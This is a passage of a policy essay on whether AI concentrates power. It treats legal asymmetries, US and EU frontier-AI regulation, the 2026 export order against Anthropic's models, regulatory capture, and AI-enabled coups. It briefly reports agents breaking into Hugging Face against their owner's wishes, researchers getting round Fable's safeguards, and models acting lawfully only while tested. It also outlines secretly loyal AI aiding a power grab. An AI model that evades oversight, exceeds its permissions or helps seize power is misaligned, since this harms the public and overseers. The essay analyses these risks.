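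Extra copies help much more if the company can create work for the tenant. Suppose it sends her 1,000 legal documents that each need a reply, and her copy can answer 20 a day, so she needs 50 days to answer them all. If the court allows her 14 days, she will answer only 280, even though each answer is as good as anything the company could write. A court rule limiting each side to ten documents would remove this advantage without giving her any more computing power.

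In other contests, only each side's share of the total effort matters. Suppose each of the company's and the tenant's AI copies sends one message to a legislator, who reads one at random. The tenant's chance of being heard is then about one in a million.

But the tenant can deter the company without having equal power. Suppose the company gains 10 by charging the fee and loses 30 if she sues and wins. Without legal help, she has a 10 per cent chance of suing and, if she sues, a 50 per cent chance of winning. The company's expected loss is 1.5, so it charges her. If a cheap model raises her chance of suing to 80 per cent, the expected loss is 12 and the company does not charge her. If the company's million copies then cut her chance of winning to 30 per cent, the expected loss falls to 7.2 and it charges her again. With these numbers, the model protects her as long as her chance of winning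 is above about 42 per cent.

### What weaker parties could gain

The strongest argument for spreading AI is that the first competent helper matters much more than the thousandth. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, an American campaign group, estimates that about 4 per cent of tenants facing eviction have a lawyer, compared with more than 80 per cent of landlords. A model that explained the law and drafted a defence might help a tenant with no lawyer far more than a landlord who already had one. A small charity that cannot afford a programmer may benefit in the same way.

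Competition can protect people who never download a model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found that the model cost half as much to use through Moonshot as Claude Opus 5.5, and reported that it scored 55 on an index of general ability, compared with 58 for Opus. An alternative like this would make it hard for other companies to charge far more for similar work.

In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues that people exaggerate the threat open models pose to closed ones, because closed companies are also cutting the cost of any given level of performance. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, cost the same as Kimi. This is discouraging for open developers but does little to weaken the case for diffusion, because customers who never leave a provider still benefit if rivals force it to keep its prices down.

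Open weights also let outsiders examine a model without its developer's permission. Konwinski compares AI with medicine and aviation, which became safer partly because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Findings about a downloaded model remain valid for as long as people use that copy, whereas a provider can change a hosted model overnight. But examining the weights may not reveal what data the developer used or chose to leave out.

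Konwinski wants to spread the ability to do frontier research as well. He proposes a research commons that would give scientists from different institutions shared access to large-scale computing power, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies. He admits that it would have less money than the largest private developers, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards methods those developers had overlooked. The commons might make outside criticism better informed, but its funders would have power over it because they could withdraw their support.

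### Where scale may decide

The strongest counterargument is that sharing a model does not share the resources that make it powerful. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) describes the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s, who hoped that small, cheap machines would free people from the giant computers of companies such as IBM. Their movement helped bring about the personal computer. AI has instead moved into ever larger data centres, because developers can make models more intelligent by using more computing power, data and electricity.

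The essay's author still thinks that legislators and institutions can prevent a monopoly on intelligence, but does not explain how. Preventing one is harder when hardware is concentrated. A company with the most computing power can run more copies, train the next model sooner and keep its best model for itself. Kimi's three-month lag is therefore less reassuring to that company's competitors than to its customers, because competitors may face models that the company does not sell.

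Falling costs do not necessarily narrow the gap either. If running a model becomes 13 times cheaper, the tenant can afford 13 copies and the company 13 million. She will now almost certainly find the best legal argument, but her chance of reaching the legislator is still one in a million. Hardware owners may even increase their lead. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold.

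The tenants would not be safe even if together they had as many copies as the company. Suppose the company has a million copies and a million tenants with one copy each. It can use 10,000 copies against the first tenant who sues, and if she loses, the others will be less willing to sue. The tenants can respond by pooling their copies, much as workers form a union. If 1,000 of them did this, they could answer the company's 1,000 documents in little more than an hour. But the company could then send a million documents, unless the court had set a limit.

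## Can public rules bind the few who hold the strongest AI?

Just as a court could limit how many documents the company sends its tenant, a public authority could limit what AI companies do with their strongest systems. Those companies could then no longer endanger people or cut off customers at will. But on Pettit's account, this ends domination only if the authority cannot act at will either.

### Four requirements

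Pettit's conditions for a state that protects people without dominating them suggest four requirements for AI regulation:

- Published rules. Anyone can read in advance what a developer must do and what will happen if it doesn't.
- An enforcer independent of the firms. The people who check a developer do not owe their jobs or fees to it.
- Little room for official whim. Officials apply the same standards to every developer and give reasons for what they decide.
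- A right to contest decisions. A developer can challenge an order in court, and people whom a model endangers can challenge a failure to act.

A regulator could reduce its officials' discretion by letting software apply the rules. Hamilton discusses a proposal of this kind by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who point out that software has no moods or pride. But they think that customers still need a way to challenge the result when a bank's algorithm decides who gets a loan, because the algorithm might just carry out its makers' wishes.

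### What existing laws bind

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

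Each company writes its own framework, so the law mostly holds it to its own promises. The company resembles Pettit's master who acknowledges a code of honour, except that a court can enforce the framework. The company can still weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification. Because only the attorney general can seek the penalty, anyone endangered by a model has to persuade that office to act.

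New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. These audits start in 2028.

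The fines are small. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), so a $1 million fine would be about a millionth of the company's value. A company weighing the consequences for itself would worry more about the publicity than the fine.

The European Union's AI Act has larger penalties. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. In 2026 the Union agreed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but it left these duties in place. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to test such models and to order a developer to withdraw one from the European market. The Commission can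 also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

Of the arrangements already in force, the AI Act comes closest to meeting the four requirements. Its rules are public, the developers do not control the Commission, and a company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. But the duties it imposes are broad, which leaves officials much to interpret. A voluntary code of practice spells out those duties, but Meta refused to sign it.

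The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Breaking a voluntary commitment is not in itself an offence, and under the accord each company hires its own auditors. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups had told the Senate that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. They wanted binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

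For now, the state laws are the main binding rules in America, and federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override them. Morrison Foerster (2025) describes an executive order of December 2025 that discouraged state regulation and called for a federal law to replace it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on one attempt at such a law. A republican has reason to want both state and federal regulation, since a state can still sue a developer that federal officials have decided to leave alone.

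### The order to withdraw two models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or transferring it to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

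The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify flaws in software. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the two sides' very different accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the method could help someone make a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed a handful of minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later reported that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws.

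On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained an additional filter, and Fable returned the next day.

The order meets one of the four requirements fairly well. The Commerce Department was independent enough to overrule one of the world's most valuable companies, although the department's information came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power.

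Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The public could read the letter containing the order only after Bloomberg obtained it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, yet covered foreigners of every nationality.

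It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sees the model's answers but not its weights, and the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it. He still finds the legal basis plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain.

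Officials had a great deal of discretion. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

Under Pettit's "tough luck" test, Anthropic had some reason to doubt that it had merely been unlucky. In February the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that a federal judge had found this label to be an unconstitutional abuse of power. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills, and the defence secretary publicly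 celebrated the June order. This does not prove that officials acted out of hostility, but without a published standard they could not easily show otherwise.

The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American customer that had lost access, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order. The controls ended a week later, and Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion then dropped the case. Although the order could be contested in court, the government was able to switch off two models worldwide for 18 days without a court deciding whether it had the power to do so.

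### Licensing without a licensing law

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing. By its own terms, the order did not authorise any licensing requirement.

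On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a general release. Later that month, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools" it could use if they did not follow the voluntary process.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. His analysis for the legal website Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), points out that the administration had still not published its framework for the process, and outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also concluded that the voluntary programme had become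 an involuntary system of prior approval.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the government had come to decide what standards a model must meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it, though no single step created a licence. He imagines an administration secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested.

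For a republican, OpenAI's case is more revealing than Anthropic's. The government interfered with Anthropic but only made a request to OpenAI. OpenAI may have thought the request sensible, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. In the republican view, the lack of interference did not make OpenAI free, just as a slave who anticipates his master's wishes is not free merely because the master never has to give an order.

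The lack of rules is what makes such a request so powerful. Suppose a company loses the same amount for every day it cannot sell a new model to the public. OpenAI waited 12 days for approval, and the ban on Anthropic's models lasted 18. If refusing a request risks an 18-day ban, refusing has a higher expected cost than waiting when the chance of a ban is above 12/18, or two in three. But nobody knew in advance how long a ban would last. A company that fears a 60-day ban has reason to comply if the chance is above one in five. If a law limited such bans to 12 days, refusing would never cost more than waiting, and the company could judge the request on its merits.

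Official discretion can still reduce private domination. Before 12 June, Anthropic alone decided whether Fable was safe enough for the public, and people an attack might harm had no say. The Commerce Department then took that decision away from the company. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that month that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

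After the June order, though, Anthropic could still close customers' accounts, and customers now knew that the government could close every account at once.

Defenders of discretion can argue that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules and that publishing the tests would help people cheat. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a way to limit cheating. The government could publish the level of computing power or hacking ability that triggers a review but keep the test questions classified. Speed is a better argument, but it supports only a temporary power. An official could stop a release immediately, but the order would expire after a fixed period unless a court extended it. Conner would allow temporary restrictions if the government disclosed them, courts could review them and Congress could override them.

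### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a change from the summer. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulation.

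| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent organisations | Block a dangerous model, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that a developer would need before release |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set binding standards, block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

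Any of these would give the government a much stronger sanction than a $1 million fine, because a developer that cannot release a model earns nothing from selling it. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. If an AI agent broke into someone's computer, the victim could seek compensation from the developer without waiting for an official to act. This is the clearest example in the three bills of a right held by the people at risk.

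MONITOR would write something close to the present system into law. That would be an improvement if the regulator had to approve every model that met a published standard. But if the regulator could refuse approval for reasons of its own, the law would make permanent what Conner worries about.

The SAFE AI draft also has a timing problem. The Commerce Secretary could start issuing emergency orders to halt models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the office that sent the June letter would have a clearer power to stop models without most of the standards meant to guide its use. Congress could avoid this by writing a provisional standard, a time limit and a quick appeal into the emergency power. This assumes that a bill passes, and a president who likes the current arrangement could veto one.

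### Who knows enough to check?

Even good rules need enforcers who understand the technology, and most of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers. The Brennan Center reports that the Trump administration had cut the staff of the government's main cybersecurity agency by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, an adviser to the previous administration, complained that the government had not hired the experts it needed and called its approvals "almost vibes-based".

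A government without its own experts has to rely on companies to tell it what is dangerous. After the June order, Anthropic promised federal testers earlier access to its models, help from its staff and a large amount of computing power. This should improve the tests, but testers who annoy the company may lose that support.

Independent auditors are the usual reply, but their independence depends heavily on who pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These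 auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

Auditing an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, because experts disagree about what to measure and a model may behave differently during a test. But the lesson about incentives probably applies to AI too. A regulator could collect a fee from every frontier developer, choose the auditors itself and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Auditors would then not lose a client for reporting bad news. The White House accord currently leaves the hiring of auditors to the companies.

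### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is normal, because an industry gains a great deal from a favourable rule while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it.

AI companies already try to shape their own rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that Anthropic had been sending legislators a draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim thinks the bill might even have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. An early version of the June executive order gave the government 90 days to examine a model. The Brennan Center notes media reports that Sacks dropped his opposition only after this fell to 30 days. Such lobbying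 is legal and can bring useful knowledge into a law, but it becomes capture when officials hear from nobody else.

Companies can also gain from a government that seems to be controlling them. In Just Security, J. Benton Heath advises readers to look at how a voluntary scheme could empower both the industry and the White House. A developer may win early approval by cooperating, and the administration may gain influence over the developer in return. Stead and Hobbs describe a longer-term danger in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, where they list corporate capture of governing bodies as one way AI could disempower most people. They warn that if governments cannot do without a company's systems, the company could resist their rules or dictate terms.

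Regulatory capture is more rewarding when officials have discretion. If one official can approve a model without giving reasons, a company needs to win over only that official. If the official has to apply a published standard and explain each decision, the company must also change the standard or defend a bad explanation in public.

John Braithwaite, who had earlier written a republican theory of criminal justice with Pettit, proposed a further safeguard with Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They would give public interest groups the same information and right to sue as the regulator, and a seat in its negotiations with companies. A company would then have to capture both the regulator and the group. A group can also become too friendly with the industry, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to be able to compete for its place. Some of the information about AI would be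 too dangerous to share widely, but group members could obtain security clearance.

Courts can help against a captured regulator as well as an overbearing one. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), several American states and environmental groups sued the Environmental Protection Agency for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court ruled that the agency could refuse only for reasons based on the law it was applying. Two years later, the agency found that the gases endangered public health. A similar right to sue could help people worried about a dangerous AI model, but a case that takes years would be of little use against a model released next week.

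### Developers in other countries

A government has direct authority only over companies within its jurisdiction. Hamilton thinks purely national regulation leaves multinational technology companies a lot of room to act with impunity, since they can serve people in one country from another.

Governments can regulate foreign AI companies that want to sell in their markets. The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model there, wherever it is based. An American company that wants to keep its European sales has to comply, and may find it easier to use the same safety process everywhere.

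Controlling access to its market gives a government much less power over open-weight models than over closed ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that governments can still act at certain chokepoints after a developer has published the weights. For example, a government can regulate local companies that host a Chinese model, but it can do little about copies on private machines. American law may limit the US government further. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent rulings leave it only a narrow path to regulating such models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include the constitutional protections for speech anyway.

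National rules can also reach too far. The June order switched off Fable for people all over the world, although only Americans could vote against the government that issued it. A hospital in France that relied on the model was in a similar position to the American colonists under the English Parliament. The European Commission could have fined Anthropic for breaking European rules, but it could not make the Commerce Department restore the service. An international agreement could give foreign users notice and somewhere to appeal. Without one, the hospital's best protection would have been another model it could switch to, ideally one Washington could not turn off.

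## Could AI remove the people whose refusal checks rulers?

Public rules for AI companies protect people only while citizens control the government that enforces them. That control depends partly on soldiers, police and clerks who can refuse an order. If AI systems did their work and always obeyed, a ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Heads of AI companies could build systems that seem to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to them. A few people could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to outplan everyone else.

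80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that large undertakings have needed large workforces, and that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Whoever runs such a project has to persuade its workers that it is at least acceptable, but AI workers might not need persuading.

Formal checks would then lose their backing. Officials obey courts partly because they fear punishment, but an AI agent does not fear prison, as O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their bosses and obey the law mainly to keep those bosses out of trouble.

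Citizens outside the government would lose power too. If machines did all the work, citizens could not pressure the ruler by striking. The careers advice organization 80,000 Hours adds that governments now have a financial reason to look after citizens, because healthy and contented workers pay more tax. That reason would disappear if AI companies provided nearly all government revenue.

### When refusal has worked

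In March 1920, a few thousand German troops marched into Berlin and declared a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor. The army's leaders refused to fire on fellow soldiers, so the elected government fled. But senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. These refusals forced him to give up after four days.

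In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. South Korean soldiers were similarly reluctant in 2024, which gave legislators time to vote to lift martial law. Machines given the same orders might have cleared the chamber before the legislators could vote.

In Beijing in May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors had him arrested and found other commanders, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. In Myanmar, doctors, teachers and railway workers stopped work in large numbers after the 2021 coup, but most of the army stayed loyal and the generals kept power.

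These cases suggest that refusal works best when the ruler cannot quickly replace the people who refuse. Kapp had soldiers but could not replace the civil servants who refused to work for him, whereas China's leaders had other generals to call on. AI could matter most by giving rulers a ready supply of replacements, even if the government still employed many people.

### How much would AI have to replace?

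Obedient AI can remove most of the protection that officials' refusals provide without replacing every official. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through 20 officials. Each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal stops the order. The order will get through about 12 per cent of the time. If AI replaces 15 of the officials and never refuses, the order will get through 59 per cent of the time, even though five people can still refuse.

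Seizing power may also take fewer people than running a country. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes carried out successful coups by persuading other forces not to intervene. Kapp had enough troops to take Berlin but lacked people to do the paperwork. AI is much better at paperwork than at patrolling streets, so it could replace the kind of staff who defeated Kapp well before it could replace his soldiers. A ruler would still need people to make arrests, but AI could help him identify those likely to refuse.

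How fast this might happen is very uncertain. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but the same chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap mostly reflects the difficulty of forecasting. The survey also predates much of the recent progress in AI. Slow automation would give legislators time to notice which jobs matter and protect them, but if automation is fast, a government could automate much of its work between two elections.

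Oil-rich countries provide some evidence on whether governments neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, following countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may therefore be dangerous mainly where other checks are already weak. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, whereas a fully automated state would not need its citizens for this work.

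Rival institutions would probably have AI too. 80,000 Hours accepts that power might stay spread out if many companies could build strong models or if competition kept making those models available to customers. People who already hold power also have strong reasons to resist a newcomer. A legislature with good AI might uncover a plot early, and journalists could quickly explain it to the public. But someone would still have to act on the warning. AI could help a court write better judgments faster, but the court would be no better able to enforce them if the president controlled every armed system.

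A would-be dictator also has to trust his AI systems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not doing what their owner wanted, and he might worry that his own would act against him. This fear could delay a coup, but it would fade as developers got better at making AI obey.

### Training AI to refuse

Developers could train AI to refuse the orders that people would have refused. Anthropic attempts this with the constitution for its Claude models, a document that it published in January 2026 and uses in training. The constitution says that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude is meant to consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can hold them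 to account, and whether they are acting openly.

Such refusals could work better or worse than human ones. Suppose copies of one model fill all 20 posts in the earlier example. Because the copies think alike, they are likely to refuse or obey together. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the unlawful order gets through 90 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for 20 people who each have the same chance of refusing but decide independently. If the model has a 95 per cent chance of refusing, the order gets through only 5 per cent of the time. A well-trained model could therefore be a stronger barrier than a whole department, but one training mistake, or one person who secretly changed the training, could remove that barrier entirely.

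The training also has to cover strange situations, such as when the people in charge of an AI are illegitimate, as they might be after a theft or a takeover of the company. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* says it is extremely unclear what Claude should do then. When Claude merely disagrees with Anthropic, it may at most object and decline to help. Passive refusal was enough to stop Kapp, and an AI that actively fought its owners whenever it thought them illegitimate would be dangerous if it was wrong.

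A deeper objection is that whoever decides what an AI refuses to do gains power. A company that defines what its AI counts as an illegitimate use of power could, for instance, train it to be unhelpful to officials investigating the company. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri 2026) argues that Anthropic's constitution is open about the company's intentions but lacks democratic authority. A team in San Francisco chose Claude's values, though people in dozens of countries use it.

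Anthropic can rewrite its constitution and retrain the model, so its promise to be bound by the document has the weakness Hobbes saw in a sovereign's promise to himself. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic has not settled who may amend the document, though he thinks it is much too early to make amendment difficult. An essay in Lawfare adds that a political constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do.

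The public could help write such documents. Abiri describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model. Their principles and the company's overlapped by only about half. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine measures and did equally well at language and reasoning. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment. Public input would make the choice of refusals less arbitrary, but the company would still control the training.

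### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe and colleagues would base the standard on public law instead of a company's values. They want AI agents in high-stakes jobs, especially in government, to serve their bosses only within the law. Earlier proposals usually required programmers to translate laws into code. Current models can read laws directly, so an agent could look up the relevant statutes and consult a lawyer about hard cases.

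O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note so that the pharmacist withholds his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person, the medical staff were deceived and the state may be immune. A law-following AI warden would refuse to forge the note. The law already bars many convicted criminals from sensitive government jobs, and O'Keefe and colleagues would similarly bar AI agents that cannot be shown to follow the law reliably.

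Law-following machines would also correct a fault in human refusal, which is that people can refuse lawful orders too. In 1920, German generals refused a lawful order to defend their elected government, which such machines would have obeyed.

But the ruler may control what counts as the law. In 2002, lawyers in the US Justice Department advised that the CIA could lawfully waterboard a prisoner, and the department later withdrew the main memo behind that advice. An AI agent that accepted such advice would have helped with the torture. If it trusted its own reading of the law instead, it could overrule elected officials whenever a statute was unclear. A law could require agents to stop and wait for a court in serious cases, which is roughly what a cautious official would do. This rule would not help much against a government like Hungary's, which weakened its courts through legal procedures.

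In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) also questions whether developers can keep AI agents obeying the law, because an agent may behave lawfully during tests but not once supervision weakens. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas but does not present them as a consensus.

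### Keeping people in the jobs that matter

A government could instead keep humans in the posts where refusal matters most. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on banning or sharply limiting government AI agents, but they are sceptical because citizens would lose faster and better services. That is a good argument for automating tax refunds, but a much weaker one for automating arrests, where an officer's ability to refuse is worth some inefficiency.

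The jury is an old staffing requirement of this kind. In 1670, an English jury refused to convict the Quaker William Penn for preaching in the street, and the judge fined the jurors and jailed those who would not pay. Another court freed them and ruled that judges could not punish jurors for their verdict. The requirement protected defendants only once jurors could refuse to convict without being punished. Like other kinds of refusal, a jury's refusal to convict can also protect the wrong people, as when all-white juries in the Jim Crow South acquitted white men who had murdered Black people.

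People also need enough time and information to refuse. An official who must approve 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has less than half a minute for each, and will probably approve nearly everything. A useful rule would therefore require human approval and limit how many decisions each person could approve. Governments will find such rules burdensome, particularly in a war against an enemy that has automated more of its forces.

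### Anthropic and the Department of War

A company that supplies AI to a state can itself refuse the state's demands, as Anthropic did in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was unprepared for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

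At a meeting on 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use an emergency law to force it to provide its services. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

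Losing the contract, worth up to $200 million over two years, would not have hurt Anthropic much, but the wider ban was a far heavier penalty. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A state that buys from a company can therefore make refusal expensive even when the company can easily do without the state's money.

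Courts gave Anthropic some protection, but they disagreed. In August the U.S. District Court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, though the department could still choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that was honest about its restrictions.

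Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree.

Anthropic's refusal was public and costly, but it was a weak check on the state. The company's restrictions existed only in a contract, and it could neither see how the department used Claude nor stop a forbidden use. Abiri points out that Anthropic's constitution does not necessarily apply to the models it supplies to the military, so those models may not refuse orders the way a soldier might refuse to fire. He also notes that American forces kept using Claude during the strikes on Iran in March because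 it was too deeply built into their systems to remove quickly.

The department also had other suppliers: Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* reports that OpenAI and xAI had accepted its terms. One official's refusal can stop an order that must pass through a chain of officials, but a government choosing among competing suppliers needs only one to accept. If three companies each independently have an even chance of refusing, all three will refuse only one time in eight. Competition between AI companies protects their customers, but it also helps a government find a company that will do what it wants.

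Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person control enough of it to stage a coup. Having several suppliers helps if a major operation needs several companies' systems to work together, since any of them might refuse, but not if the government can give the whole job to the most obedient one.

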